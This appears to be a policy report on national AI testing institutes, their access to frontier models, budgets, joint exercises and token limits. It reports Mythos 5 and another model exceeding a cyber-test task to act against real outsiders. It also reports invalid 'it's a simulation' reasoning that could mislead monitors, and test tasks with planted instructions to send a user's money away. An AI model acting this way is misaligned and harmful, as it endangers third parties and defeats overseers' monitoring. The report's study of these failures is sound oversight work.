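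Japan's AI Safety Institute has mainly helped companies test their own products. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes guides to evaluation and red-teaming, and a free testing tool that the institute released in September 2025 with its source code and data. About ten companies then joined a task force to discuss improvements to the tool. The report lists in-house evaluation as something still to develop, which suggests that the institute could do little frontier testing of its own by March 2026.

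In October 2025 the Japan AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic. The two would exchange information on how companies can evaluate their models' capabilities, limits and risks, according to the institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025). The published summary does not mention access to models.

In May 2026 Nation Thailand's *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Japanese government and some companies would get Mythos within two weeks, while it was still closed to the public. By 5 June the government and some financial institutions had it, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). The EU's agency, ENISA, did not get access until September. Testing skill is unlikely to explain Japan's earlier access, since its institute was still planning to acquire that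 skill. Japan was given Mythos for cyber defence, after other selected organisations had received it, and there is no sign that Japanese testers influenced its safeguards.

Japan now wants to do more of its own testing. In December 2025 the prime minister ordered ministers to expand the Japan AI Safety Institute to 200 people, about the size of Britain's institute. In a later presentation, the Japanese institute said it was working towards doing its own evaluations of AI, as Britain's AISI does, and used Mythos to show why such tests were needed. A draft revision of the national AI plan in June 2026 also called for closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*.

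### South Korea

In November 2024, South Korea opened an institute that aims to become a hub for Asia, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025). South Korea has the strongest legal basis of the five countries because its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on developers and provides for a safety institute.

The strictest duties apply to systems trained with computing power above a threshold set by decree. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, have a process for monitoring and responding to incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents, inspect the company's premises and order the company to stop or correct what it is doing.

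As enacted, the Act does not require a developer to hand over a model before release. It also does not specify technical access to a model, whereas the EU's rules specify access to source code and weights. The ministry might argue that its inspection powers extend to models, but a foreign developer with servers abroad could resist. The maximum fine for ignoring a corrective order is 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible sum for a frontier developer.

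In 2026 the ministry also agreed to cooperate with Anthropic, signing a memorandum a day after the company officially opened its South Korean office. According to Digital Today, the memorandum covers the effect of AI on cyber attack and defence, red-team tests of autonomous agents, and the safety and misuse of models in a Korean-language context. Unlike the Japanese memorandum, these plans involve testing Anthropic's models, but the announcement left open whether South Korea would get them before release.

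### Singapore, Canada and Australia

Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its national institute. The centre supplies testing tools and hopes they will become international standards. Canada built its institute with help from other domestic organisations, and AISI announced a partnership with it in May 2024. In Australia, a national research institute was doing this work in early 2025, and the country has since created an AI Safety Institute.

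The three institutes have research and advisory roles. It is unclear whether any of them has examined a frontier model before general release, or what each has agreed with developers. Their best-documented tests are the ones they ran together.

### The network and its new name

The institutes cooperate through a network that the United States started and that first met in November 2024. Its ten members are these five countries plus Britain, the United States, France, Kenya and the EU.

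At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and a change of mandate to match, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. Britain now coordinates the network.

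The United States remains a member of the network but does not appear among the participants in its second and third joint exercises. It still tests models directly with Britain, and seems to prefer working with one capable partner to working with nine. In July 2026 the two countries published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The UK AI Security Institute said Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

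### Fraud and leaked passwords in nine languages

The network held its first joint testing exercise in November 2024 and its second in February 2025. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, with first results in July 2025, tested agents instead of conversation. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full.

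One part of the exercise dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another with hacking. The five countries and Britain divided the work as follows.

| Country | Fraud and leaks | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led this part, ran the tests, graded Hindi | No part |
| Japan | Checked the English grades, graded Japanese | No part |
| South Korea | Checked the English grades, graded Korean, tried other model sizes and settings | Analysis |
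| Canada | Translated and graded Farsi | Analysis |
| Australia | Checked the English grades, proposed extra measures | Ran tests |
| Britain | Took part | Led this part, ran tests |

France, Kenya and the EU's AI Office also took part. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, and the AI Office ran some of the hacking tests.

To check for fraud and leaks, the testers gave each model a task and simulated tools, such as one for reading files. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the model opened contained a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A third kind required care, such as noticing that one of a batch of tweets the model was asked to post contained a password.

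The institutes translated the 156 tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, and tested two models as agents. Model A, a large model with closed weights, passed about 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% by language. Model B, a smaller model with open weights, averaged about 23%. The best results in the earlier exercise on conversation were about 99%. That exercise used different models and topics, but the drop is large enough to suggest that safety training for chat carries over poorly to agents.

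Overall, scores were slightly higher in English than in the other languages, but only because of Model A. Differences between languages may be due to chance. The testers ran each combination of model and language once, and with 156 tasks and a pass rate near 50%, chance can move a score by about eight percentage points either way.

Agents also needed some competence to pass. They failed if they refused a harmless task or could not get their tools to work on tasks that called for care. But poor competence could also make a model look safer, as in the Canadian team's work on Farsi. When the user's own request was harmless, both models resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English, so a government that saw only the scores could have concluded that they were safer in Farsi. The team thought the models were simply worse at following instructions in Farsi, because they often began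 a harmful task and then failed to finish it. It expected them to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

Two other language models graded the same work as the humans. One disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The models were usually too lenient, and in one case they classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a country whose language has little training data cannot safely leave the grading to software.

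### What the hacking tests found

In the hacking part, two open-weight models attempted 40 professional-level tasks and 79 easier ones, ten times each. The testers varied the set-up to see how much it affected the results. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes.

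Seah and colleagues warned that the last result might not hold for stronger models, and in 2026 AISI and the security company Irregular found that testers do need large token budgets to measure what recent models can do. An institute that had adopted the 2025 limit as a standard would have underestimated newer models.

The exercise also exposed faults in the tests. On the easier set, a keyword search found signs of a fault in the test machine, such as a missing file, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The tasks could still be solved another way, but some of those failures are better evidence of a faulty test than of a weak model. Nine teams reading the same records are more likely to catch such problems than one team.

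### Why the institutes used released models

Seah and colleagues wanted models of different sizes, some with open and some with closed weights, and agents that could use tools. They do not explain why they used models that were already available. One likely reason is that anyone can run an open model without asking its developer, while testing an unreleased one would have required a company to trust nine governments with it. The institutes also had little need for a new model, since their main aim was to improve testing methods.

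The account identifies the models only by letters. That may have made it easier for nine governments to agree on publication, but it limits how the results can be used. For example, a bank in Nairobi can learn that agents are easy to trick in Kiswahili, but it can't tell from the account which agent to avoid.

### What one institute can tell another

Britain and Australia signed a memorandum on 25 May 2026. According to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, their institutes will share information about frontier capabilities, research findings and good practice in testing, and may exchange staff. The announcement does not mention sharing access to models, which was part of Britain's 2024 agreement with the United States.

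It also leaves open whether "findings" include results from confidential tests before release. AISI can freely share its published reports, its software and anything it learns from models with public weights. Results from an unreleased model are harder to share, because a developer that gives one government its safeguard designs will presumably want a say in which others learn of their flaws. Telling Australia that a model can break into a company network would help it prepare, but including a working jailbreak would add little to that warning, and each additional recipient would make a leak more likely.

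Staff exchanges may help institutes share testing methods. For example, an Australian who has spent six months at the UK's AISI goes home knowing how to run a test, even if they can't take the results with them.

### The Paris Call

In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Seven weeks later, on 9 November, a smaller group of governments signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security together with companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

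The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, including Canada, and was still open to others. The version in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Neither list includes the United States, Australia, Singapore, South Korea, Google or Meta.

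The demand for mandatory testing became much weaker once companies were involved. Under the Paris Call, developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer could therefore keep this promise without involving a government institute. Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1, which METR tested and AISI did not, would probably have complied. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth, a criticism that is hard to dispute on outside testing.

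The passage on publication could be worth more to smaller states. The signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and stress test results. They do not define "non-sensitive", so a cautious developer or government could withhold almost anything. But even a modest repository would let a country without early access compare results that now appear in different forms or not at all.

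### Own tests, borrowed findings or shared methods

A smaller state that wants warning of a dangerous new model gains most from another institute's findings. AISI already has the specialists and, usually, access to the models. Canada and Singapore would each have to persuade the same few companies to give them the same access, and developers might well find five more sets of testers a burden with little benefit to them.

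A country that relies on another country's institute for test results is also affected by every gap in that institute's access. AISI did not have early access to Mythos 5.1, so it had no early results on the model to give Australia. Any American limit on British testing therefore affects other countries too.

A state's own tests are most useful on questions that the larger institutes have little reason to study. The British and American institutes are unlikely to spend weeks on fraud in Telugu or on how a model handles Korean honorifics in a phishing email. A smaller institute can start this work the day a model goes on sale, without special access, and its government learns about the product its citizens use. The work can also give the institute something to offer a developer, as South Korea's agreement with Anthropic on Korean-language risks suggests.

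Joint exercises take the longest to produce useful results. The full account of the third exercise appeared six months after the first results, and by then the models it covered were well behind the most capable ones. Its lessons about faulty test machines and lenient graders can still make later tests more reliable, but they are not warnings about particular models. It makes sense for a country such as Canada or Singapore to first secure a formal right to AISI's confidential findings, then test released models in its own languages, and treat the joint exercises as staff training.

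## What testing bodies need: money, staff, computing power and secure facilities

A government with access to a frontier model still has to test what it can do. In July 2026 AISI reported that its estimate of the best models' hacking ability rose about sevenfold when it let them work longer on each task. Later that month, models in one of its tests acted against real people outside the test. Thorough testing needs money and computing power. Testing safely also requires facilities that AISI did not yet have, although it was probably the best-equipped of these bodies outside the United States.

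### What each body can do with a model

AISI can run most kinds of test itself, from simulated hacking to attacks on safeguards. It has more than 100 technical staff, according to the science department's annual report (DSIT, 2026).

CAISI can work in classified settings with specialists from other American agencies. Anthropic has offered staff and computing power to the government's evaluators, which would let CAISI do more with its own budget but would also make it rely more on a company it tests.

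The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal right of access to AI models but few staff to examine them. Christoph described its unit for models with systemic risk as small, and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. If the Commission demanded a model's weights, it would probably have to hire outsiders to do much of the testing. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is presumably better placed to assess a model's hacking ability than its knowledge of biological viruses.

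Smaller institutes can borrow methods. AISI gives away its testing software and an engineering guide, and in July 2026 the institutes' network completed its first guidance on good practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). These save an institute in Nairobi or Ottawa months of development, but it still needs staff who can tell whether a poor result comes from a weak model or a faulty test.

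### Budgets and staff

British announcements often combine money for testing with money for other things. The Prime Minister's Office said the 2026 Budget allocated another £500 million to testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists an additional £120 million for AISI, which would be 24% of the £500 million if it is part of that sum. The £120 million covers research and technical standards as well as testing.

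The same announcement includes other programmes that may make Britain safer but do not give AISI more testers. It provides £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. A new biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using AI models.

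AISI separately supports outside research through the Alignment Project, a group of funders. In March 2026 a minister said the project was distributing up to £27 million, according to Parallel Parliament. The money goes to research on making AI systems follow their operators' goals.

The table lists recent figures on capacity. They measure different things, so they do not rank the bodies by size.

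| Body | What the figure measures | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Technical staff | More than 100 | July 2026 |
| AISI | Additional funding for testing, research and standards | £120 million | October 2026 |
| AISI | Computing power | "Substantial", with no amount on its home page | Undated |
| CAISI | Evaluations completed | More than 40 | May 2026 |
| AI Office | Staff that an outside report recommends for supervising general-purpose models | At least 160 by 2030 | May 2026 |
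| Japan's institute | Staff after a planned expansion | 200 | December 2025 |

The recommendation for the AI Office comes from a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which Christoph cites. The Commission may not have accepted the recommendation.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays less than private companies do, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, but they also credit it with bringing top technical people into government. Some of its staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which suggests that some specialists will accept lower pay. AISI tells applicants that they will have computing resources and "priority access to top models". A long loss of access, like the one that seemed possible in September, could therefore hurt recruitment as well as testing.

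AISI's next annual figures may appear in another department's accounts. In July a minister told Parliament that the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. The move may give AISI more influence with ministers, but the effect on its budget will be hard to judge if spending is grouped differently in the new accounts.

### How a small test budget hides a model's ability

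Testers have to decide when to stop a model that has not solved a task. They usually set a limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Extra tokens can be used for one long attempt, in which the model explores and corrects its mistakes, or divided among several shorter attempts, any of which might succeed.

Many tests use one fixed compute limit and report one score. AISI's *More compute, more capability* raised the limit in steps and tracked each model's overall success, how reliably it succeeded, how many tokens it needed and the hardest task it could reach.

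Models solved steadily more of AISI's narrow hacking tasks as the token limit rose. They solved about 8% of the tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more, and some needed up to 50 million. The newest models did even better with more than 100 million. On public tests of software engineering, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

Low token limits reduce measured performance most on long tasks. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 METR software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt with the time a skilled person would need. Each doubling of the human time multiplied the tokens required by about 1.6 to 2 (roughly a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0). The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit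 below 30 million tokens.

AISI then calculated each model's time horizon, defined here as the length of hacking task on which it has an 80% chance of success. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models at the time, the same change raised the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. A ministry that saw only the results for 2.5 million tokens might think the best models could handle just a short technical job, when they could do more than a day's skilled work.

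Testing at the lower token limit also made progress look slower, because newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones. For models released in the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. AISI had earlier estimated, at the lower limit, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would double it about every three months (4.7 ÷ 1.6), though the two estimates cover different periods.

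AISI has tested the link between human time and tokens only for hacking and software, and individual tasks vary a lot. Extra tokens help most when a model can check its work, such as by running code. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within the usual limit. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. The main finding, that a model's score is too low if it is still rising when testers stop, is still sound because it doesn't depend on a precise trend.

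Suppose an institute runs 80 tasks ten times each and pays $2 per million tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, testing one model costs at most $4,000. With a limit of 50 million, it costs at most $80,000, and testing 30 models a year could cost $2.4 million. AISI can afford that, and a small institute might be able to afford it for a few models. Long attempts also take hours to run and produce records that somebody has to read, so they are harder to fit into a week of early access.

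MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that the most informative tests may be expensive. AISI is working on ways to predict the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones, and to define the smallest budget that gives a meaningful result. Both would help institutes with less money. They would also matter for the American framework, which covers models partly based on their hacking ability. A test that stops too early could leave a dangerous model outside the framework.

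### The security incident of July 2026

The July incident happened during a routine comparison of a new simulated network with an older one. AISI tested seven models on the two networks, in 122 runs overall. In ten of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model went beyond its task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, about a fifth. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so the count overstates how widespread the behaviour was. AISI found no real-world harm from the actions, but acknowledged that in several cases human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier,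 had prevented it.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff reviewed the model's activity, declared an incident and stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. The behaviour had started on 25 July, and AISI could have caught it sooner if it had been monitoring the evaluation itself.

AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so they did not break out of a sealed facility. The access let them download tools, as a real attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had not specifically told the models to leave outsiders alone.

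In some runs, faulty test instructions made matters worse because they made the task appear unsolvable unless the model went beyond its limits. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because a model also behaved this way in runs where it had everything it needed.

AISI then checked its past work. It had scanned about 40,000 older test records, containing nearly four million messages, by the time of iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It also paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had made three changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre:

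- Staff now have to justify giving a model internet access, and can restrict which parts of the internet it reaches.
- Monitors watch evaluations as they run and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- Staff design each test on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and check that it can solve the task in the intended way.

AISI was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October, about two months after the incident. Even if Anthropic had submitted Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, AISI would have had to leave out its riskiest cyber tests because of the pause.

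To find out why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, AISI researchers later rebuilt the original test as a simulation, observed the model in it and asked the model about the limits of its task (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. This might suggest an honest misunderstanding, but the model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

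Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure in the model even when its written reasoning refers to a simulation. They also warn that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning could accept such a justification.

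AISI (2026) wrote in the blog post accompanying the investigation that a test facility must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This is the right standard for a body that switches off safeguards as part of its job. AISI was investigating its own mistake, which is a reason to want an independent review as well. It said in August that it intended to have METR carry one out.

### Testing without the developer's consent

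Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a testing body can download the model without asking for access, run it for as long as it likes, remove its safeguards through further training and examine its internals. Neither the developer nor the White House can revoke this access. Developers of closed models rarely give testers this much.

AISI used this freedom in July 2026 to estimate how many months open models trail closed ones at hacking. AISI and CAISI also jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 that month, although its developer is not among the five companies with announced CAISI agreements.

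Testing a large open model takes more of an institute's own resources, because it has to find the machines to run the model and staff who can adapt it well enough to bring out its full ability. An institute without these resources would underestimate the model, even if it had complete legal freedom to test it.

AISI still depends on companies even when it tests open models. To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, it needs good test results for the closed models, ideally with their safeguards off. Its findings on open models also come too late to influence their release.

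### Could private evaluators do the work?

Private evaluators already do much of what a government body does. METR examined Mythos 5.1 before release when AISI could not. UK AISI and the security company Irregular each studied the effect of larger test budgets on hacking tasks and got similar results, even though AISI limited tokens and Irregular limited the number of turns a model could take. Private companies can also pay specialists more, and a government could hire these companies instead of competing with them for staff.

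The July incident does not support the idea that private facilities are safer, because private evaluators had similar failures. OpenAI reported that Irregular meant to keep some of its tests off the internet, but a configuration mistake let models reach it. Anthropic traced four incidents to tests built by one outside partner. Its models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected them. AISI misjudged a risk that it took knowingly, while these evaluators did not know that the models were online.

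Anthropic's response also shows how much more computing power a developer can use on such a problem. It scanned its records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other incident as serious. AISI checked about 40,000 of its own records. The two searches had different purposes, but few public bodies could run one as large as Anthropic's.

Independence is a better argument for a public tester. A developer chooses its private evaluator and can switch to another after an unwelcome report. AISI also relies on developers' goodwill, but its survival doesn't depend on their business, and it can take a serious finding straight to the prime minister.

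Governments also have knowledge that they cannot easily share with contractors. If a model proposes a way round a difficult step in making a chemical weapon, published science may not show whether the idea would work, but a defence laboratory might know from classified research. An intelligence agency may know which kinds of network a hostile state is trying to enter, and testers can use that information to check whether a model would help. Anthropic and Microsoft have praised this expertise, but outsiders have little way to judge how much it improves the results because the most informative examples would be secret.

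This advantage is not absolute, because a government can give private specialists security clearance. Handing over the duty to act on a test result is harder, because a company can warn the government that a model is dangerous but cannot prepare hospitals and utilities for an attack. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how Britain should respond to incidents involving AI agents.

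Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure, and that Britain's national accreditation service certify the firms that meet them. Private testers could then handle many commercial products, while AISI's specialists concentrated on work that needs secret information or early access to a model. They also warn against spreading AISI's technical staff too thinly. The plan would help with that only if setting the requirements took less time than doing the tests.

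The government would still need its own experts to judge contractors' work. A contractor that stopped each attempt at a long hacking task after 2.5 million tokens could truthfully report that the model had failed every task. An official who had never run such a test might accept that result without asking, as someone with AISI's experience would, how the model did with 50 million tokens.
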